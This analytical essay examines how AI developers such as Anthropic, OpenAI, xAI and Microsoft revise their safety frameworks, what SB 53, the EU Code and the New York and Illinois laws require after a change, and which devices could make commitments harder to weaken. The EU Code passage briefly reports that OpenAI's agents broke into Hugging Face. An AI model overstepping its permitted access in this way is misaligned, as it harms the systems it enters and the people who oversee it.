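One objection to scrutinizing every loosening is that companies will promise less. A reader of thezvi's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously. If a company that promises a lot and later retreats is treated worse than one that never promised anything, the safest choice is to promise nothing. Karnofsky, who has a related concern, wants people to ask whether a revision is good on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening is bad in itself.

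The tests would discourage some promises, which is useful when a company doesn't expect to keep them. Such promises can win recruits and silence critics while giving the public nothing. A company that is unsure can still publish its plans without calling them promises. thezvi suggests that Anthropic say what it is "intending" to do and stop using the word "committed". It could also state a promise's conditions next to the promise instead of in a footnote.

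The risk is that companies will also avoid promises they could have kept. Critics can reduce this risk by judging how strong a framework is as well as whether it is getting stronger or weaker, as scoring rubrics do. A developer can also loosen a flawed rule and still pass most of the tests if it publishes evidence of the flaw, replaces the protection and gives people notice. It would then have a better claim to be believed the next time it made a promise.

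## What does the law require when a framework changes?

California and the European Union already regulate how large developers revise their frameworks, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. None of these laws prohibits developers from weakening their frameworks. The three states mainly require developers to disclose changes and follow whichever version is in force. The EU Code also sets a minimum that a framework must meet.

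| Law | What the developer must do after a change | What the framework must contain | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification | Ten subjects, at whatever strength the developer chooses | The Attorney General, who can sue |
| EU Code, under the AI Act | Explain the change in a changelog and send the new text to the AI Office within five business days | Measurable risk tiers and a rule against proceeding when risk is unacceptable | The AI Office |
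| New York, RAISE Act | Update the framework after a material modification | Much the same as in California | The Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification | Much the same as in California | Independent auditors, from 2028 |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, these developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

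The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Zhu applies "material" to single commitments, whereas SB 53 applies it to the whole framework. A developer could therefore argue that changing one "will" to "may" does not materially modify a long document. A justification also doesn't have to list what changed. If a developer gives the reason "We updated our thresholds to reflect the latest science", readers would have to compare the old and new versions to learn whether the thresholds rose or fell.

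SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessment, security for unreleased models and risks from internal use. The developer therefore couldn't delete its thresholds, but it could raise them to any level.

One of the ten subjects is how the developer revisits and updates the framework. If a framework requires the board to approve every amendment, and an executive changes the text without that approval, the developer has arguably failed to comply with its own framework.

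Such a failure can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, under section 22757.15 of the same code. The same maximum applies to a missing document or a materially false statement about compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit may deter developers more than the penalty.

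SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but the law has no such exception for a developer that breaks its framework. Anthropic, for example, disagreed internally about its 2024 autonomy tests, in which it followed one of two readings of an ambiguous passage. Under SB 53, a company in that position might be excused for saying that it had complied, but it could still owe a penalty for the breach if a court preferred the other reading.

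### What the EU Code adds

The AI Act is binding law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary tool for complying with it. Developers that sign the Code agree to meet the Act's requirements in the way the Code describes.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with frameworks, requires a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated" for every update, whether or not the change is material. Signatories must also give the AI Office the unredacted text of the updated framework within five business days of approving it internally.

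They must also reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate. One such reason is a serious incident or near miss involving "their models or similar models". So after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's competitors might have had to reassess their frameworks too.

Signatories have to tell the public less than they tell the AI Office. They must publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information. If a developer covered by both regimes approves a material change on Monday, 7 December 2026, the AI Office must have the text by 14 December. The public may have to wait until 6 January if California's 30 days run from the approval, but the developer must then publish the framework itself and describe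 any redactions.

The Code sets minimum requirements for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. The requirement to define a tier in advance resembles a promise that Anthropic dropped in March 2025, to define the next safety level before reaching the current one. Because the Code names manipulation, a signatory can't drop it from its assessments the way OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. This probably explains why OpenAI and Anthropic both cover manipulation in their compliance documents.

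Signatories also agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and they must add safeguards and assess it again. None of the three state laws has a comparable rule. The weakness of the Code's rule is that each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The developer must justify these criteria and include a safety margin, but the Code sets no maximum level of risk.

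A second weakness is that the standard for frameworks could fall if most developers came to accept looser methods. Frameworks must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, and it defines best practice as what developers themselves accept as best at the time.

According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. Its powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million,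 far more than California can impose for a single violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. Developers must update their frameworks every year, or sooner after a material modification, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

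The final law is milder than the version New York's legislature first passed. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that developers still have to publish their safety plans but no longer have to do so before releasing a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the original amounts. A developer that repeatedly breaks the law could still pay more in New York than in California.

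Illinois became the third state to use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its rule on amendments is the same as California's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers must review the framework at least annually and publish any material modification with a justification within 30 days.

Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the auditor's tasks include judging whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assessing its internal controls and identifying material deviations. The auditor must also check whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to implement its framework, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer sends a redacted report to the state's Attorney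 General and emergency management agency, and publishes it with a summary of the findings.

Audits help because a regulator in California would otherwise usually need a whistleblower or an incident to learn that a developer had skipped a test. But none of these audit tasks includes judging whether a revision was wise. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current text will accept every unannounced change as the new baseline. A developer that loosened a rule in January could therefore pass an audit in December with no mention of the old rule, unless the auditor chose to compare versions.

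### Loosening a rule before a release, or breaking it

Two hypothetical developers have the same rule in their frameworks: "Before release, an outside laboratory will test every model for help with biological weapons." No laboratory is free until April, but both developers want to release a model on 5 March. On 1 March, developer A changes "will" to "may", publishes the new text with its reasons, and skips the test. Developer B skips the test without changing the rule.

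| | A loosens the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | Lawful, if A is truthful about what it did | A violation, with a second one possible if B claims that it followed its framework |
| EU Code | A must send the AI Office the new text and a changelog, and must still justify using no outside evaluators | B must give the same justification and has also failed to implement its framework |
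| Illinois audit | The auditor compares A's conduct with "may" and finds no breach | The auditor should report the missing test |

Under the state laws, Company A has avoided the penalty by publishing a document. The EU Code treats the two companies more alike because its rules on independent evaluation apply regardless of what a company's framework contains. A signatory that uses no independent evaluator must show that it meets the Code's conditions for an exception.

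Under California's SB 53, a large developer that releases a new model must publish a report that includes how far third-party evaluators were involved. Readers could therefore learn that no outside laboratory had tested A's model. But SB 53 does not state when a modification to a framework takes effect. If A had published its new rule on 31 March instead of 1 March, it would be unclear which version A had to follow on the day of the release.

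The state laws thus give developers a reason to rewrite inconvenient rules, and another reason to write "may" in the first place, since a developer cannot break a rule that only permits something. But the laws also make a promise more dependable until the developer changes it. Before 2026, B would have faced no penalty under SB 53. A ban on loosening frameworks would have stopped companies from correcting bad tests, and it might have discouraged them from promising anything beyond the minimum. California's legislature claimed no more than this for its law, declaring that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

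### Which document carries legal force

A developer with two frameworks may be legally bound by only one. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's RSP and its Frontier Compliance Framework both fit that definition, but Anthropic uses the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal requirements, so the duty to comply most clearly applies to that document. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the RSP, the Attorney General would first have to argue that the RSP was also part of the company's legal framework.

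SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Anthropic could therefore be penalized for lying about whether it had followed the RSP, even if it could not be penalized for failing to follow it.

OpenAI is in a similar position. It published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Promises in the Preparedness Framework, or in the blog posts that followed the Hugging Face attack, may not be enforceable as framework commitments unless the compliance document incorporates them.

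Anthropic goes slightly further than SB 53 requires by keeping a changelog in its compliance framework. The entries, which Zhu reproduces, show that Anthropic has changed its voluntary framework, the RSP, first and then updated the compliance framework to match. Anthropic made its AI research threshold harder to cross in version 3.4 of the RSP on 8 July 2026, and revised the corresponding threshold in the compliance framework on 24 July. The compliance framework's legal status did not prevent the change, and for 16 days Anthropic had two different thresholds for the same danger.

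The changelog also shows that a justification can reveal little about a change. In March 2026, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four of the framework's categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The entry doesn't state whether any tier became stricter or looser. Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions from the portal that hosted them, so readers can't compare the texts to find out. Section 22757.12 requires developers to publish a modified framework but not to keep the old one available.

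xAI has a single framework, which it renamed the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework two days before SB 53 took effect. When it dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty in June 2026, it took the replacement almost word for word from the EU Code's own test of acceptable risk. The Code also requires measurable tiers for the risks it names, which xAI may define elsewhere in its framework.

Zhu found no published account of xAI's June revision, which made 44 material changes. If SB 53 covers xAI and the revision as a whole was material, xAI had to publish a justification by the end of July. Zhu does not allege a violation, and xAI may have published a justification that Zhu did not find. Still, of the revisions in the study, this one most obviously raises the question of whether a developer met the new duty.

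### When a legal minimum replaces a stricter promise

Microsoft used to promise "an explicit discussion" every six months of how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026, it changed this to "at least every twelve months". The company said the change was to align with regulatory obligations.

SB 53 and the EU Code both allow at most twelve months between framework reviews. A company that reviewed its framework every six months would have complied with both, so the law permitted Microsoft's change but did not require it.

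The change weakens the promise, though there are reasonable arguments for it. A company with several yearly legal reviews may gain little from an extra discussion in between, one thorough review could be better than two hurried ones, and the words "at least" still allow for more. But the episode shows that a legal minimum can lead a company to lower a stricter voluntary promise to match it. Companies may do this more often as lawyers take over the drafting, because every promise above the minimum in a legally binding document creates a risk of penalties and brings no legal benefit.

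### Has SB 53 made revisions easier to follow?

Early evidence shows no drop in silent revision since SB 53 took effect. On the strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as silent, Zhu found a silent revision rate of 60 percent (92 of 153) in the three revisions published before the law took effect and 67 percent (160 of 239) in the five published afterwards. On the lenient reading, the rate rose from 23 to 35 percent.

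These figures don't show that the law made disclosure worse. Even if all the changes were independent, a seven-point gap on the first measure could easily arise by chance. The two groups also contain different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, and Microsoft has the highest rate of all.

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions from both before and after the law. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. Their combined rate barely changed, from 61 percent before the law to 63 percent after it.

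The comparison is also an imperfect test of SB 53 because Zhu measured the companies' main frameworks. Anthropic revised its RSP in February, but its legal duty applies most clearly to its compliance framework. A better test would track the documents that companies treat as legally binding, but outsiders cannot do this for Anthropic because of its withdrawals.

### Zhu's proposed duty to list every change

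Zhu argues that California and the EU both require the wrong thing. A justification explains why a framework changed, and a changelog entry on "how" it changed can be as vague as "sharpened". Neither has to state which commitments changed. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text.

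Microsoft's entry could have been "Discussion of improvements: every six months before, at least every twelve months now. Weaker." This is barely longer than the company's actual entry about "adjusting the update cadence", and readers would have learned what changed and that the new commitment was weaker. Anthropic's version 3.0 would have required 86 entries, a long list but much shorter than the 14,000-word explanation the company published.

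The main weakness of such a rule is that a developer could follow it without helping readers. Zhu writes that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically", but also warns that companies might publish redlines that mark every edit without flagging the important ones. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the duty includes stating the direction of a change, a redline alone can't satisfy it, as the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's RSP showed.

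A separate list would let the developer decide which changes are material and whether each one strengthens or weakens the framework. Developers would often be tempted to call a mixed change a clarification, and even Zhu's coders, who had written rules and no commercial stake, sometimes disagreed. A regulator would need someone to check the lists and a definition of "material" that applies to single commitments, which SB 53 lacks. The EU's AI Office is best placed to check them because it receives every signatory's updates in full. It could compile the lists itself under the existing rules, but the public would benefit only if it published them.

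## What could make a commitment hard to weaken later?

A complete list of changes would show readers that a developer had weakened a promise, but it wouldn't stop the developer from weakening it. Preventing that requires making the developer worse off if it drops the promise than if it keeps it. Economists have long studied how people can set up such consequences for themselves in advance.

### Promises that are best to make and later best to break

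Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their options. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind his army can't retreat, so the enemy has to believe he will fight. If he only announced that he would fight, the enemy would know he could still change his mind.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even sincere announcements can fail. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it says it will not build dams there. If people believe this, they stay away, and the government never has to refuse anyone. But once houses stand on the plain, building the dams is better than letting the houses flood. People foresee this and build there anyway, and the government then pays for the dams.

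A promise to pause when a model reaches some threshold can immediately attract recruits and reassure officials. By the time a model approaches the threshold, the developer has already enjoyed many of the benefits and now faces the drawbacks of pausing. Even a developer that meant the promise could then conclude in good faith that it should drop it.

### When is a promise worth keeping?

As a simple rule, a developer keeps a promise as long as:

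gain from dropping it < (chance of being noticed × reputational cost) + fixed cost

The fixed cost is what the developer owes under a law or contract, such as a fine or damages, regardless of public opinion. The figures in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Gain from dropping | Chance of being noticed | Reputational cost | Fixed cost | Expected cost | Keeps the promise? |
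|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people compare versions | 50 | 30% | 100 | 0 | 30 | No |
| A monitor checks every revision | 50 | 80% | 100 | 0 | 80 | Yes |
| Few people compare versions, but a contract sets a penalty | 50 | 30% | 100 | 25 | 55 | Yes |
| The promise would delay a major release, and everyone is watching | 200 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 | No |
| The same, with a large penalty | 200 | 100% | 100 | 150 | 250 | Yes |
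| Everyone is watching a company with a poor reputation | 50 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |

Better visibility protects the promise in the second row but not the one in the fourth, because a developer that is seen weakening a promise can lose no more than its reputation. Visibility therefore helps most with minor promises that a developer might otherwise drop silently. Anthropic openly announced the end of its pause promise, so a better changelog would not have preserved the promise.

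A fixed penalty can protect a promise even if the public isn't paying attention, although somebody still has to detect the change and enforce the penalty. The penalty must also apply to weakening the promise, not just to breaking it. California can fine a developer for breaking its framework, but not for loosening the framework if it properly discloses the revision.

How much breaking a promise damages a developer's reputation depends on who cares about the promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to use recruits' preferences to influence competitors. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. Anthropic would presumably lose some recruits if it dropped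 such a practice.

But reputation restrains a developer less once people stop trusting it, because the developer loses little by breaking a promise that few people believe. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after version 3.0 of its RSP and may doubt its new ones.

### Notice periods and stricter votes

A notice period would require a developer to announce a weakening months before it took effect and follow the old rule until then. This would make the change more visible, and the developer would gain less from it because it couldn't use the looser rule for a model it was about to release.

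If the RSP had required 90 days' notice in 2025, the narrower security standard that Anthropic published on 14 May would have taken effect on 12 August. The old standard would still have applied on 22 May, when Claude Opus 4 launched, so Anthropic would have had to meet it, find adequate interim measures or delay the launch.

Anthropic's amendment rule has no notice period, and the deadlines in California's SB 53 and the EU Code start only after a developer has made or approved a change. A developer could add a notice period to its own framework. California's Attorney General could then arguably enforce it, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

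A developer could evade a notice period by deleting it first, unless the period also applied to its own removal. The developer could also announce weaker rules it might never need, to keep the option open. Or it could leave a rule unchanged and grant an exception, so a notice period for amendments would need to cover exceptions too.

Another way to make a commitment harder to weaken is to require more votes to loosen it than to tighten it. The board that loops described had six directors, three of them chosen by the Trust. If loosening the RSP had required a two-thirds majority, at least one of the Trust's directors would have had to vote for it. Tightening could still have passed by a simple majority.

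The directors would have to uphold this rule themselves unless the company put it in its charter or bylaws, which shareholders might be able to enforce in court. Anthropic currently uses the same procedure for amendments that strengthen its framework and amendments that weaken it.

If weakening a commitment takes a stricter board vote than tightening it, it can be hard to decide which vote a revision needs. Some revisions weaken a commitment in one way and tighten it in another, and developers would be tempted to describe a weakening as a clarification. The safest rule would be to treat any unclear change as a weakening. Even then, a stricter vote does little if the directors all think alike.

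### A veto for an independent body

If Anthropic changed "in consultation with" to "with the approval of" in the amendment rule of its safety framework, its Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto revisions that weaken the framework.

A veto is stronger than a notice period, which a determined company can wait out. But the Trust would need to see drafts early and understand them, and its members would have to be willing to oppose the company's leaders. The veto would also have to cover its own removal, or the board could remove it whenever it wanted.

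An outside body could also control the definitions a framework depends on. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that standards organizations such as ISO or the US agency NIST write a common list of "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that lead to a dangerous one. Developers would then adopt the list by reference instead of writing their own thresholds.

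Anthropic has redefined "highly capable" twice without changing the promises that depend on it. If a standards body had set the definition, Anthropic would have had to persuade that body to change it or visibly stop using it. However, standards bodies can take years to agree, and companies often help write their standards. Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could establish a preliminary consensus among developers. That would be faster, but the Forum's members are the companies that the definitions are meant to restrain.

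### Charters and contracts

A company's charter is harder to change than its safety framework. In Delaware, a company normally needs approval from its board and from the holders of a majority of its voting shares to change its charter. A charter could state that the company will not remove outside testing from its framework without a shareholder vote.

Directors' existing duties are much broader. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. When Delaware's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, she required its directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions.

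These duties limit the reasons directors may act on, but they don't prevent any particular revision. A director who accepted Anthropic's argument against pausing alone could say that dropping the promise served the public. The duties are also hard to enforce because the public generally can't sue over a public benefit corporation's duties, though shareholders can. A shareholder vote would add little protection at Anthropic while its co-founders hold most of the ordinary votes and agree with one another.

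Contracts can set a fixed cost for weakening a commitment. A bank could buy access to a model on the condition that the developer maintains the safeguards in its current framework, and the bank could cancel and collect damages if the developer doesn't. The bank would enforce the promise itself. But it mainly cares about its own risks and might waive a safeguard against biological weapons in return for a discount. The contract would probably be confidential, so outsiders might never learn of the waiver.

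Government contracts could even make safeguards harder to strengthen. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security, a presidential memorandum directs agencies to ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval. This requirement covers particular systems rather than developers' frameworks, and a military has good reasons to avoid unexpected changes to its tools. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a system might need permission before adding a filter. The Pentagon had also pressed Anthropic that year to loosen its restrictions, so a government customer won't always want stricter safeguards.

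### Outside evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Fortune). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

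An evaluator embedded with a developer's staff may notice exceptions and reinterpretations that don't appear in the framework's text. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started receiving this access. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, adds that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer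 data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Who has this access |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge | Nobody named |
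| Third | Roughly what an employee can | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

METR's right to publish matters most here, because an evaluator that needed permission to publish would do much less to help the public notice a weakening. Anthropic can't block METR from publishing its findings about risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions.

These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi still concludes that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they pledged. METR's access is substantial, but anyone who expected full employee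 access in September has a fair complaint.

Evaluators have less power over revisions than over breaches. If Anthropic changed "will" to "may" in the RSP, METR could confirm only that staff were following the weaker rule. METR might see a draft before the board approved it, but its right to publish without a veto covers risks, incidents and practices, and may not cover drafts. Anthropic could fix this by letting METR publish its own list of weakened commitments before each new version takes effect.

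The companies also choose their evaluators, and the pledge is easy to weaken. Amodei calls it voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalize Anthropic's steps "over time". Version 3.4 of the RSP predates the pledge, so Anthropic could end METR's access without amending that version.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers could make their promises depend on one another, so that each would follow a rule only as long as the others did. Unlike most existing competitor clauses, this agreement would be meant to keep everyone's standards high. A developer that dropped its safeguards to get ahead would expect its rivals to do the same, which would reduce its gain. If dropping a promise were worth $50 million while rivals kept theirs but only $10 million once they dropped theirs too, the prospect of minor damage to its reputation might be enough to make a developer keep its promise.

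Rivals would enforce the agreement by loosening their own safeguards, so the public would bear much of the harm. The threat is useful only if nobody has to carry it out, and a false rumor that one company had cheated could make the agreement collapse. Outside evaluators could reduce that danger by checking each company's claims. Amodei similarly argues that permanent evaluators would help companies set standards together because others could verify what each was doing.

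A commitment tied to competitors' safeguards would be safer if it could only make a company's rules stricter. If several companies copied Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, one company's improvement could raise standards at all of them, but the promise wouldn't stop them from loosening their rules later.

Competition law is another obstacle. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A pause promise is partly a promise to delay products, and an agreement to do that may be harder to defend than one to share safety methods. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

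### Does the White House accord limit revision?

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026. Each agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the work. These commitments do not directly limit how a company revises its safety framework, and none requires it to give notice or get approval before weakening the framework.

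The accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* says an outside auditor must assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company lowered its target for blocking dangerous biology requests from 99 to 95 percent, an auditor could truthfully report that a filter that blocked 95 percent was operating as intended.

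The companies can also choose different auditors and standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord might make some changes more embarrassing. If Meta abolished its outside audits, critics could point to its chief executive's signature. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the agreement isn't legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. Until then, it mainly adds to the reputational damage a company could face for weakening its commitments.

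### A minimum set by law

A developer can't remove a legal minimum by rewriting its own policy. The EU Code already partly provides such a minimum for companies that sign it. A stricter law could require outside testing and let a regulator stop the release of a model that failed, even if the developer's framework allowed it.

Amodei has called for such a law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 he proposed requiring AI models to be tested by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks, much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft. In November, he added embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development to his legislative proposals.

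These proposals fit Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause promise. If a company can't pause because its rivals won't, a law that binds all of them would remove much of the problem. Williams and Freund argued in March that Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong regulation by its own logic.

Legal minimums also have weaknesses. Strict rules are easiest to pass before they restrict an important company, so legislators face the same temptation as developers to weaken them later. A company can also satisfy the law with one document and run its business by another. thezvi cites Anthropic's separate compliance framework as evidence that companies will do this, and therefore worries that developers who want to could produce the required risk assessments without taking them seriously.

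Qualified auditors would help make commitments harder to weaken. Crowell & Moring note that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent evaluation. If regulators approved the auditors, a developer would have less freedom to choose a lenient one.

### The danger of a permanent bad rule

The main objection to all these devices is that they could protect bad rules as well as good ones. Williams and Freund don't expect current frameworks to remain fit for purpose, and they warn the industry not to settle too early on one approach. Pistillo reports that critics faulted the early frameworks for lacking a clear mechanism for regular updates.

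If an outside body had vetoed any change to Anthropic's old sixfold safety buffer, Anthropic might have had to keep running tests that could not show what the policy required them to show.

The best answer is to slow down any loosening of a commitment while leaving developers free to tighten it at once. A company could lower a threshold the same day it discovers the threshold is too high, but it would have to publish its reasons and wait before raising one it thinks is too low. This makes sense when a mistaken delay means losing some money or convenience but a mistaken release could cause a catastrophe.

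Stricter rules aren't always safer. A filter that blocks more biology questions may also block people developing vaccines, and tests run more often may be done less well. A developer may also promise less if it knows that promises are hard to withdraw. It could avoid some of these problems by marking a new commitment as a trial for the first year and applying the notice period or stricter vote only afterwards. Readers would then know how much to rely on the commitment.

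The devices also differ in how long they can keep a bad rule in place. A 90-day notice period delays a company's correction by at most 90 days, while a veto could block it indefinitely. Notice periods therefore suit technical rules, such as testing intervals and safety buffers, which developers will often need to correct. A veto is easier to justify for a promise such as notifying the government about a dangerous model, because new science is unlikely to make that promise harmful.
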